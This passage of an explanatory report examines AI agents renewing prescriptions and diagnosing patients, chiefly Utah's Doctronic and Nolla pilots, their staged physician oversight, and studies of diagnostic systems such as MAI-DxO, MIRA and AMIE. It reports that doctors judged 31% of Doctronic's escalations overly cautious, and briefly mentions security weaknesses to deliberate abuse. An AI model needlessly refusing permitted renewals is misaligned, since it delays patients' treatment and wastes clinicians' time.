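Approving finished work does little to maintain the skill of doing it, though. Patron's partner remained in charge of the note and never had to work out whether the claim was out of time. The College itself warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one should reject it. That warning applies to doctors who approve an agent's decisions as well as to those who ask for its advice. A profession that wanted to preserve its skills would have its members decide some cases before seeing the agent's answer. If the agent is better than they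 are, the patients in those cases will get somewhat worse care. Hospitals already accept a similar drop in quality when trainees treat patients.

### What would change their minds

Before AI renews prescriptions by itself, the College wants independent, peer-reviewed studies to test the system in varied real clinics, on patients who represent the population. The studies would need to check for missed problems, medication errors, wrong approvals, wrong refusals and worse results for underserved groups. Clinics would also need a way to report harm and near misses. Yet the College also insists on "appropriate physician oversight" in any autonomous service, without saying whether reviewing a sample would be enough.

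The AMA seems open to persuasion too. Under its October framework for agents, AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). The June resolution also told the association to study how states might regulate and license autonomous systems, which suggests that its supporters thought sufficient evidence was possible. The title of another AMA article, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, continues "Not AI", so any such licence would have to be of a new kind.

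The State Bar of California holds that a lawyer cannot delegate professional judgment or candour to AI, and it has named no result that would change its position. A lower error rate would not answer its objection, which is about who owes the duty. Rule-makers would have to decide that a firm or an AI company can owe it instead. Evidence of accuracy can still reduce how much a lawyer has to read, as it already does for contract summaries under Opinion 512.

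## The view that autonomy should be granted one task at a time, and Utah's trials of it

Some people would decide separately for each task how much checking an agent needs. A professional would approve everything the agent did on one narrow job, then check less if it did the job well. The next job would start with full checking again, because a good record of renewing blood pressure tablets is little evidence that the agent can diagnose chest pain. Garfield's planned move to sampling follows the same logic in law.

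Hospitals already give trainee doctors independence one task at a time. In 2005 the Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate coined the term "entrustable professional activity" for a task that a supervisor can hand over separately from others. A trainee first watches the task, then does it with the supervisor in the room, then with the supervisor on call, and finally alone. She may stitch wounds alone while she still needs help with a chest drain.

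Granting autonomy one task at a time suits AI because its abilities are so uneven. Even the JAMA essay that argues for AI working alone leaves out radiology. Moving in steps also offers a way to address Ezekiel Emanuel's complaint that the rules prevent the trials that could test his claim.

But an agent's record is less informative than a trainee's. A trainee who renews prescriptions safely has been through medical school, so her supervisor can assume she would also recognise a stroke. Safe renewals alone don't justify that assumption about software. A company can also replace the model behind its service overnight, and the old model's record may not apply to the new one.

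### Proposals to license AI

Several writers have suggested that clinical AI should need something like a doctor's licence. David Blumenthal, who once coordinated US policy on electronic health records, and Bakul Patel, formerly of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argued in *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that regulators should treat generative AI less like a device and more like a clinician. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues explored licensing in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). Device rules suit generative AI poorly because the FDA clears a device for a stated use, such as finding nodules on a lung scan, while a language model will attempt almost any medical question. Licensing boards already regulate people with broad abilities by limiting what each may do and punishing those who exceed the limits.

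The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress from Representative David Schweikert of Arizona, would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if it has permission from both the state and the FDA.

Licensing AI agents would partly answer the objection that they have no licence to lose, because an agent's maker would lose income if the licence were revoked. But a licence would fit the task-by-task view only if it listed the tasks the agent may do. A doctor's licence is general, and the exams for it are good evidence of competence because people who pass them usually also have abilities the exams don't test. AI models have been passing such exams for years, but few people concluded from this that the models could run a clinic.

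Bressman thinks Utah has in effect already given "something that is not human a medical license", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The state disagrees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks for a limited period, and that the office can end an agreement at any time. A doctor has much stronger protection against losing a licence, so an AI company in Utah is in a position closer to a trainee's.

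### What Utah waived for Doctronic

Utah's legislature created the office in 2024 and let it run a regulatory sandbox, in which the state waives some rules for a product for a limited time and sets conditions in return. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign the agreement. Doctronic's chief executive signed the first medical agreement in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

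Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed although it is titled a draft, the state's licensing division will not treat prescription renewals by Doctronic's AI as unlicensed practice. The agreement also exempts the AI from a duty under Utah's telehealth law to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available. The division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient.

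The division has agreed not to enforce several licensing standards against a doctor whose only role is to lend a name to the refills, although the patient can still sue. That promise is hard to reconcile with the office's FAQ, which tells patients that a licensed doctor's name is on every refill and that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals have not changed.

The Associated Press reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives would not tell a reporter whether they had asked the FDA for permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Utah's patients therefore have the state's safeguards but not the FDA clearance that Schweikert's bill would add.

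The original list had about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. It excluded controlled substances, such as opioids. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company also excluded injectable drugs. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug or change a dose.

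### From identity check to pharmacy

Under the agreement, the patient who wants more lisinopril creates an account, proves her identity through an outside company and uploads a photograph of the bottle or its label. Software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks the patient's name on it against hers. The system then searches Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for more recent records. If it finds a different dose, a doctor licensed in Utah takes over.

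Next, the AI asks her to confirm the drug, the dose and the reason she takes it, and asks whether the treatment is working. It also asks about side effects, symptoms, allergies, other medicines and supplements, new illnesses, and whether she has had the blood tests the drug requires. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to her pharmacy or escalates the case.

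The AI must escalate when a case falls outside the guidelines, looks too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests that the drug may be causing harm. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the order came from an AI and can also refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The patient pays $4 and, after a limited number of renewals, must see a clinician in person or by video.

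Most of these triggers depend on what she tells the AI. Lisinopril and spironolactone are both on Doctronic's list. If another clinic prescribed the spironolactone, Surescripts may show the prescription, but not whether her potassium has risen to a dangerous level. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions, writing in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026, found nothing in the public documents indicating that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. They concluded, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

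### How much the doctors check

The agreement set out three phases. Doctors would approve renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received them, review renewals for the next 1,000 patients after it received them, and then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Later accounts differ. Fierce Healthcare reported that doctors would check only 10% of cases in the second phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since said it changed the contract so that doctors must approve 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can move on. The office must also approve the move.

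The office's account is the best guide to the terms now in force, because the office is a party to the contract. The office mentions no change to the later phases, and in November Nonalgorithmic still described doctors reviewing the next 1,000 requests afterwards. The current rule therefore appears to be that the first 250 prescriptions in each group need approval before they take effect, the next 1,000 are reviewed afterwards, and from then on a sample of 5% to 10% is reviewed each month. Fierce Healthcare's 10% probably refers to this monthly sample. It is unclear whether each group needs its own 1,000 reviews.

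The original list sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, from heart drugs to contraceptives. If those are the groups, the change means doctors will approve at least 2,250 renewals, instead of 250, before the last group moves on. Counting by group fits the task-by-task view better, since 250 renewals of mostly blood pressure tablets and antihistamines would have shown little about blood thinners. But common drugs can still fill a group's quota while a more dangerous one hardly appears.

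The agreement's first term ended in October 2026. The office can extend the agreement but had not announced a decision in its FAQ. Nonalgorithmic was still describing the service as open in November.

### The first results

Fierce Healthcare gives figures for the first five months, when doctors approved every renewal:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases.
- The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.
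- The AI declined to renew in the other 28% and escalated them. Doctors judged 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give its size. If it was 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals. The first doctor would have questioned about 16 of them, and about five would have been accepted by neither doctor. A sample of that size would be too small to rule out a rare but serious error.

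The figures would be weak evidence of safety even if the sample were larger. The reviewing doctors work with Doctronic, which wants to move to the next phase. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they would probably miss anything it had failed to collect.

The 97% figure is also flawed because a second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only turn a disagreement into an agreement. If second doctors had also looked at the approved renewals, they would probably have questioned some of them.

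Doctronic can also act on the escalations that its doctors thought unnecessary. Adam Oskowitz, its other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This change may be right, because needless escalations delay treatment and waste doctors' time. But the company would be loosening a safeguard on the advice of its own reviewers, and the 91% figure would then apply to an earlier version of the system.

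Doctronic's application had relied on a study its founders co-wrote, which covered 500 urgent-care visits by video or telephone. The AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of the visits. On the task-by-task view, this result should carry little weight, because treating a new complaint is a different job from renewing an old prescription.

The state has released less. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious harm. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at worst. An outside security test had found possible weaknesses to deliberate abuse. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

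The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the most recent data, which the radio station KUER published in October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. That is far below the 72% of the early months, but the two rates probably measure different things, because a patient may fail the identity check, ask for a drug that is not on the list or give up halfway.

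In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. We can't calculate an error rate without the total number reviewed, but requiring a doctor's approval may have protected someone in these cases. Doctronic reports no harm to any patient. However, for at least the first seven months, doctors had to approve every renewal before it went to the pharmacy. The absence of harm therefore reflects the AI and the doctors together, and is weak evidence of how safe the AI's renewals will be without that approval.

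### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board demanded an immediate suspension. It argued that a doctor must reassess the patient for every refill, for much the same reasons that the American College of Physicians gave in June. The board warned that without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Its members also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the service launched. The parties had signed it more than two months before the launch, so there had been time to consult the board.

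The state refused the next day. The directors of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was approving every renewal, so patients were already receiving the standard of care, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory and that it should have held a public meeting to agree on its letter, which 11 of its 14 members had signed.

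The reply addressed the immediate concern, but it defended the AI's renewals on the grounds that doctors had approved them. That defence will no longer apply to a group of drugs once doctors stop approving its renewals, which is the stage the board was worried about. The state did promise that the system would have to prove safe first, but that promise depends on the evidence, which has so far come mostly from Doctronic.

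The board now has a working group that meets the AI office regularly and comments on proposals before the state approves them. Its chair, the family doctor Alan Smith, was still doubtful in July. Speaking for himself, he told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed.

### Renewing without the full record

Two weeks after refusing to suspend the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office accepted that the record can contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's note that the patient should stop the drug. A pharmacy record does not reliably show any of these. The office also accepted that this information matters most in long-term illness,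 which is what the trial covers.

It then argued that clinicians in ordinary care often have no better information. Doctors covering for a colleague clear queues of refill requests with little review of each patient, and telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for people they have never met. A Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill, typically of 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation. Requiring the full record would also exclude some of the people the trial is meant to help, because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care doctor.

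The office considered three options:

- **Require the record.** The AI could renew only if it could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video visit.
- **Recommend it.** Doctronic would encourage patients to share the record or book the free visit, and would note the reasons of those who declined.
- **Change nothing.**

It recommended the record. Its comparison with ordinary care is fair up to a point, since a patient whose only alternative is a hurried doctor may be better off with an AI that asks about side effects every time. A pharmacist's emergency refill is a weaker precedent because it covers a short gap, whereas Doctronic's patients can renew for 90 days and then renew again.

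The office also argued that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the full record would add little. The same memorandum contradicts this by proposing that Doctronic have recent blood results before it renews the blood thinner apixaban, and a blood test on file for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. Both drugs were on the list, as was levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that also requires blood tests. The memorandum proposes no similar rule for lisinopril or spironolactone.

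The office could have required the record, or at least the relevant test, only for the drugs that need it. This would have protected the patient on lisinopril without turning away someone who wants an antihistamine, and it would have better fit the idea of judging each task separately.

Easier renewals could also prevent harm. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because people do not take their medicines as prescribed, and Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty in getting the prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. That 30% includes people who cannot afford the drug, and an AI renewal would not help them. *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*, from Emory's Winship Cancer Institute, reports that academics also see a possible benefit in carefully defined settings if people with chronic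 disease take their medicines more regularly. The trial has not yet shown that AI renewals have this effect.

Finally, the office wanted Doctronic to change its terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In late August, the JAMA Internal Medicine paper still reported terms that capped damages and denied any doctor–patient relationship. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says publicly that its agreements forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

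However, it lists only a few changes to Doctronic's contract. One is the new way of counting the first 250 prescriptions. The others remove flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. The list does not include the recommendation about records or the proposed blood tests.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has since allowed a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. In October 2026 it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). August AI will renew prescriptions, as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will assess patients and guide them through physical therapy exercises, which *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots,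 outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes as care after childbirth.

Nolla Health's pilot goes furthest, because its AI diagnoses patients and starts treatment. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes how it works. A patient with acne pays $4.99 a month for an app, scans their face and fills in a medical history. The AI identifies the type of acne, scores its severity and recommends one or more of eight approved topical treatments.

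| Trial | Approval before effect | Review after effect | Sampled review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals a month |
| Doctronic, as amended | First 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 | 5–10% of renewals a month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 prescriptions | Next 400 patients, reviewed weekly | At least 10% of prescriptions a month |

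Although diagnosing a new patient is the harder task, Nolla needs fewer approvals than Doctronic, probably because its mistakes would do less harm. The office says it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, and Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the side effects of the eight treatments are limited to local irritation or dryness. The greater danger may be that the patient has a condition other than acne, which a doctor in the room might recognise.

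The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also requires the software to refuse or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Two doctors must approve each of the early prescriptions. A company can apply to move to the next stage only if the doctors and the AI agree in at least 95% of cases and the AI has never missed one of the exclusions. After a severe reaction, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to having doctors approve every prescription.

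These terms improve on Doctronic's because two doctors review every early prescription, so one can catch an error that the other would have let through. Doctronic's second reviewer saw only the disputed cases. However, both the software and the doctors still rely on the patient to say that she is pregnant.

The state has also brought in outsiders to check the companies' claims. Early in the Doctronic trial, Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, complained that there was no plan for an independent evaluation, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing Doctronic's results for the state. In the newer pilots, auditing firms and academic health organisations will read anonymised records of the AI's decisions and test its safeguards. University of Utah Health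 and Intermountain Health, two large hospital systems, have signed contracts to test AI tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

Outside evaluators remove the most obvious conflict of interest. But if they read only the AI's own records, they will miss anything patients didn't tell it. To find those omissions, someone would have to check some of the decisions against patients' full medical records or contact the patients later.

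In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello accepts that most of Doctronic's drugs are low risk but warns of scope creep, in which agreeing to one use of AI quickly leads to many more. Utah went from letting AI renew prescriptions to letting it diagnose acne in nine months. That expansion is consistent with the task-by-task view, because Nolla's AI has to start from full approval and earn its own record. A more serious problem is that Utah is supervising the new pilots in much the same way as the first, though it hasn't finished checking whether that method caught Doctronic's mistakes.

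## How well AI diagnoses and manages patients without help

Doctronic's early results show how the AI and its reviewing doctors performed together. To learn what AI can do alone, researchers have to score its answers before anyone corrects them. They have done this with published puzzle cases, old hospital records and, since 2025, patients waiting for an appointment. In most of these studies the AI diagnosed at least as well as the doctors, but it did not treat patients without a doctor in any of them.

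### Hard cases with a price on every test

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced Microsoft's MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), which makes a language model work like a panel of doctors. Microsoft tested it on 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published for teaching. The paper also introduced a way of testing that is closer to practice than handing over the whole case at once. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Every visit and test adds to a bill, so researchers can score both the accuracy of a diagnosis and the cost of reaching it.

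One model plays five roles in the panel. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks for errors. The panel then asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis. For example, if tuberculosis and lymphoma were at the top of the list, the panel might order a cheap blood test for tuberculosis before paying for a biopsy. Users can also limit how much the panel spends.

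Microsoft published its latest results in the journal Science in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of the puzzle cases. Doctors diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. A cheaper setting of the system still scored 81% at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

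*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), an earlier and more widely quoted announcement from Microsoft, said the system was more than four times as accurate as experienced doctors. Medical Economics reported that the doctors in that comparison had no textbooks, colleagues or AI tools. Few doctors would tackle a baffling case that way. When they could look things up, the ratio fell to 2.3. They still worked alone, though a hospital would normally give such a patient to specialists or a team.

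Microsoft's second set of cases, from emergency departments, is more typical of ordinary practice. MAI-DxO scored 80% on these and the doctors 47%. Begeek's *DxO : l'IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) reports that the results depend heavily on the underlying model and that the system's gains are limited in emergencies. Much of the system's accuracy therefore probably comes from the model rather than the panel. In the 2025 tests, the panel raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points.

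Published puzzles are also solvable, because editors choose cases with known answers and print the clues. Patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whose doctors could not diagnose them, are a harder test. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* covers 90 of these patients, half of whom had waited more than seven years for an answer. Two language models found the diagnosis in 13.3% and 10.0% of cases, compared with 5.6% for clinical review. The better model's lead over clinical review was statistically significant, but it still missed the diagnosis in nearly nine cases in ten. Published puzzles also leave out minor illnesses such as colds, so they can't show how often an AI would look for a rare disease in a patient who has nothing serious.

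### A whole emergency visit in simulation

MIRA, an agent with 11 tools, works through a simulated emergency visit in which it has to manage the patient as well as diagnose the disease. Ferber and colleagues ran it on 574 past cases covering eight conditions, and its diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of them. It missed two of 148 appendicitis cases, but was right in only 72.4% of pneumonia cases and 77.6% of urinary infections.

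Doctors then worked through 311 of the same cases using the same interface and simulated patient. Four board-certified specialists were right in 78.1% of them, compared with 87.8% for MIRA. A second group, made up of two specialists and four doctors still in training, scored 71.1%.

The *Peer Review File* that Nature published with the paper contains several reasons to doubt that the gap would be as large in a hospital. The simulated patient drew its answers from a summary that a doctor had written after the diagnosis was known. One referee called it "a perfect historian", unlike real patients, who ramble, forget and contradict themselves. The researchers had also excluded cases with ambiguous diagnoses. Both choices made the job easier for the doctors too, but they removed the part of emergency medicine where a doctor's experience might matter most.

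The same referee objected that MIRA ordered more tests. It requested 51.1% of the blood values in the original records, compared with 28.3% for the specialists. The researchers replied that the extra tests were cheap blood work and that the specialists had ordered slightly more scans. That is a good answer on cost, but the specialists in the study were probably less thorough at a research screen than they would be at work, since the hospital's own doctors had ordered more than three times as many blood values for the same patients.

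Scoring can also favour an AI by accident. In the first version of the paper, the AI matched 94.6% of the drugs that patients were already taking and the doctors matched 5.1%. This gap mostly reflected how people fill in forms, because the doctors had often written "continue home meds", which is normal practice, and the scoring gave them no credit for it. After the referees prompted the researchers to correct this, the board-certified group differed from the hospital's record in only 11.5% of decisions.

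Every patient in the main test had been admitted to hospital, so MIRA had no chance to admit someone unnecessarily. Ferber and colleagues therefore built 80 more cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), including about half in which the patient could safely go home. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a bed and nine of the 42 who did not. Admitting someone unnecessarily is safer than sending home someone who needs a bed, but 38 patients are too few to establish that MIRA rarely makes the second mistake. An agent that wrongly sent home 7% of such patients would still have about a one-in-sixteen chance of making no errors in 38 cases.

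Making the simulated patient anxious hardly affected MIRA's accuracy, but changing the patient's sex lowered it by 10 percentage points. The drop was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and the paper describes MIRA's performance as stable. But a test with only 80 cases could easily have missed a real effect, so the effect of the patient's sex should be tested on more cases before anyone relies on the agent.

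MIRA ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer model would probably do better. On the other hand, GPT-4o may have seen some of these records in training, because credentialed researchers can download them. Ferber and colleagues think this unlikely but cannot rule it out.

### Early in a real emergency visit

A diagnosis is hardest, and often most urgent, when the patient has just arrived. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on the real records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 model and two senior doctors each listed the likely diagnoses at three stages of the visit, using only what was in the record by then. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and could rarely guess. The table shows the share of lists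 that contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage of the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (first assessment on arrival) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admitted to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients and the better doctor about 42. By admission the difference had shrunk to two patients, which was smaller than the difference between the two doctors. The AI's advantage was largest when it had the least information. But two doctors are a small sample, and both worked only from text. At the bedside they could have seen that a patient was grey and sweating. The researchers also point out that emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding who needs immediate treatment and who needs a bed, rather than making a diagnosis.

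A second study from the same month, by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, seems to contradict this result. It tested how language models reason as a case unfolds. HealthDay (2026) reports that the models were good at the final diagnosis but poor at the differential diagnosis, the early list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Every model failed more than 80% of the questions about that list.

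The two studies marked the lists differently. Rao's team failed any answer that wasn't fully correct, according to 2 Minute Medicine, so a model that named four of five expected conditions got no credit. Brodeur and colleagues gave full credit if the patient's actual disease was on the list. For example, if a patient with a sudden severe headache turned out to have migraine, a list that put migraine first but left out bleeding around the brain would get full credit under Brodeur's method but fail under Rao's.

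Doctors would also fail many questions under such strict marking, so the 80% figure is less bad than it sounds. But strict marking is appropriate for judging whether an agent can work alone. A doctor who reads an incomplete list can add the missing bleed and order a scan, while an agent working alone will probably not look for a condition it has not thought of.

### Patients in a clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) in a setting closer to ordinary care. Between April and November 2025, AMIE interviewed 100 patients of a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess. The patients typed their answers at home, up to five days before their urgent appointments. AMIE kept a running list of possible diagnoses and of facts it still lacked, and used both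 to choose its next question. At the end, it told the patient which diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.

A doctor watched every conversation live, with instructions to stop it if the patient was in danger, became distressed or asked to stop, or if the exchange could lead to clinical harm. The doctor never had to stop one but spoke up three times, once to rule out an emergency by asking about symptoms, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming.

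It is encouraging that none of the 100 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be up to about 3%. At that rate, a clinic that sees 1,000 such patients a month would have about 30 dangerous conversations a month. The patients were also at lower risk than most. Staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints, and anyone whose main language was not English or who had no device larger than a phone. Even so, two participants revealed during the chat a pregnancy or mental health concern that their booking had not mentioned. An agent open to all patients would see such cases regularly.

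Eight weeks later, three doctors read the records of the 98 patients who had attended their appointments and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 90% of cases. It was in the top three in 75% of cases and first in 56%.

These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the "right" answer was a clinician's judgement. The clinic had sent AMIE's list to the clinicians before the appointment, and in 57% of their replies, those who had read it thought the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did. Some may have settled on a diagnosis because AMIE suggested it. AMIE also did well on the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, though its accuracy tended to be lower for them.

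The researchers also had AMIE write a management plan for each patient, which neither the patient nor the clinician saw. Other doctors compared these plans with the clinicians' own, without knowing who had written each one. They found no significant difference in how appropriate or safe the plans were, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. The clinicians had a large advantage because they could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's interview. It is impressive that AMIE came close without an examination or the medical record. However, most of the clinicians had AI help, so the result should not be read as a comparison between AI and unaided doctors.

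### When the AI and the doctor agree

The study of 500 urgent-care visits that Doctronic relied on in its application to Utah is larger, but its method is weaker. The AI agreed with clinicians on 99.2% of treatment plans, and its leading diagnosis matched theirs in 81% of visits. According to Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians*, the company's own research group wrote the study with researchers from the University of California, San Francisco. A language model did part of the marking, alongside human experts.

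The two percentages suggest that treatment plans did not have to match closely to count as consistent. The AI and the clinician chose different leading diagnoses in about 95 visits, yet the researchers found their treatment plans inconsistent in only about four. Different diagnoses do sometimes call for the same treatment. For example, a patient with a cold and one with mild flu may both need rest and fluids.

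In a study of 461 urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles, the AI and the doctor agreed in 56.8% of visits, as UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* reports. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cited these visits in their reply to Wachter. The study counted agreement only when the diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals all matched exactly, according to ACSH's *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?* The rate depends heavily on that definition, so it does not show that Doctronic's AI is nearly twice as good as the one at Cedars-Sinai.

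The Cedars-Sinai researchers also had experienced doctors rate the plans as optimal, acceptable, insufficient or potentially harmful. The raters considered 2.8% of the AI's recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the treating doctors' decisions. This is some of the best evidence for AI alone, since it comes from real visits and assesses potential harm. Its main weakness is that it leaves out visits in which the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation. An agent could work in the same way and pass the rest to a doctor, but its record would then apply only to the easier patients.

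Doctronic also reports that its AI had no "clinical hallucinations", by which it means invented symptoms, made-up diagnoses or treatments that the patient's data did not support. An AI can pass that test and still do harm by leaving something out, for example by never asking whether a patient takes a blood thinner.

### How a high score can hide dangerous mistakes

Most of these studies report accuracy first, a measure that counts every error equally. Suppose two AI systems assess the same 1,000 clinic patients with chest pain, of whom 50 are having a heart attack and 950 have something harmless.

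| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks recognised, out of 50 | 30 | 49 |
| Harmless pain recognised, out of 950 | 940 | 880 |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 92.9% |
| People sent home with a heart attack | 20 | 1 |
| People sent for needless tests | 10 | 70 |

System A is more accurate because harmless pain is so common that identifying it correctly largely determines the accuracy score. But System A also sends home 19 more people with heart attacks, who may die, while System B orders 60 more unnecessary rounds of tests. System B is therefore better if missing a heart attack is more than about three times as bad as testing someone unnecessarily (60 ÷ 19 ≈ 3.2), and nearly everyone would put the ratio far higher.

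Giving credit for a list creates a similar problem, because the list counts as correct even if "heart attack" is fifth, below four kinds of muscle and stomach pain. A doctor who sees the fifth item may order a heart tracing, but an agent that treats only the first will send the patient home with antacids. AMIE's leading diagnosis was wrong in 43 of 98 cases. A careful agent would not act on that diagnosis alone, just as a careful doctor often treats a likely cause while testing for a dangerous one. When AI works alone, researchers should therefore score the actions it takes as well as the diagnoses it lists.

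Brodeur and colleagues used written teaching cases to look separately at diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. OpenAI's o1-preview listed 92% of these diagnoses in the typical case, but 62% or fewer in a quarter of the cases. It did not do significantly better than the doctors or the older GPT-4, although it had far outscored both on how well it set out its reasoning. The comparison used only 18 cases, so it could have missed a real difference.

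Harm from treatment should be measured separately from diagnostic accuracy. A specialist checked the 468 prescriptions MIRA wrote for 56 patients and found no serious drug interactions, allergy conflicts or doses unsuited to the patient's kidneys. However, 3% gave the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. The rate per prescription is low, but patients averaged more than eight prescriptions each, so a ward using MIRA would see such errors often. A pharmacist or ordinary software could catch many of them.

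Errors of omission are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. MIRA requested 53.5% of the procedures that patients had received, compared with 38.3% for the board-certified doctors, but it still omitted nearly half. Some of those omissions may have been harmless, since the hospital's choices were not always the only reasonable ones. A doctor would have to review each case to find out which omissions mattered.

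### The parts of the job that remain untested

High scores in these studies may not carry over to the rest of a doctor's work. MIRA requests findings from a physical examination that a person has already carried out. AMIE and o1 worked from text, without hearing a patient's breathing or seeing a rash. AMIE has managed illnesses over several visits only in simulation, where it did at least as well as doctors, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In real follow-up, some patients stop taking their tablets, don't come back or develop a second illness that changes the treatment of the first.

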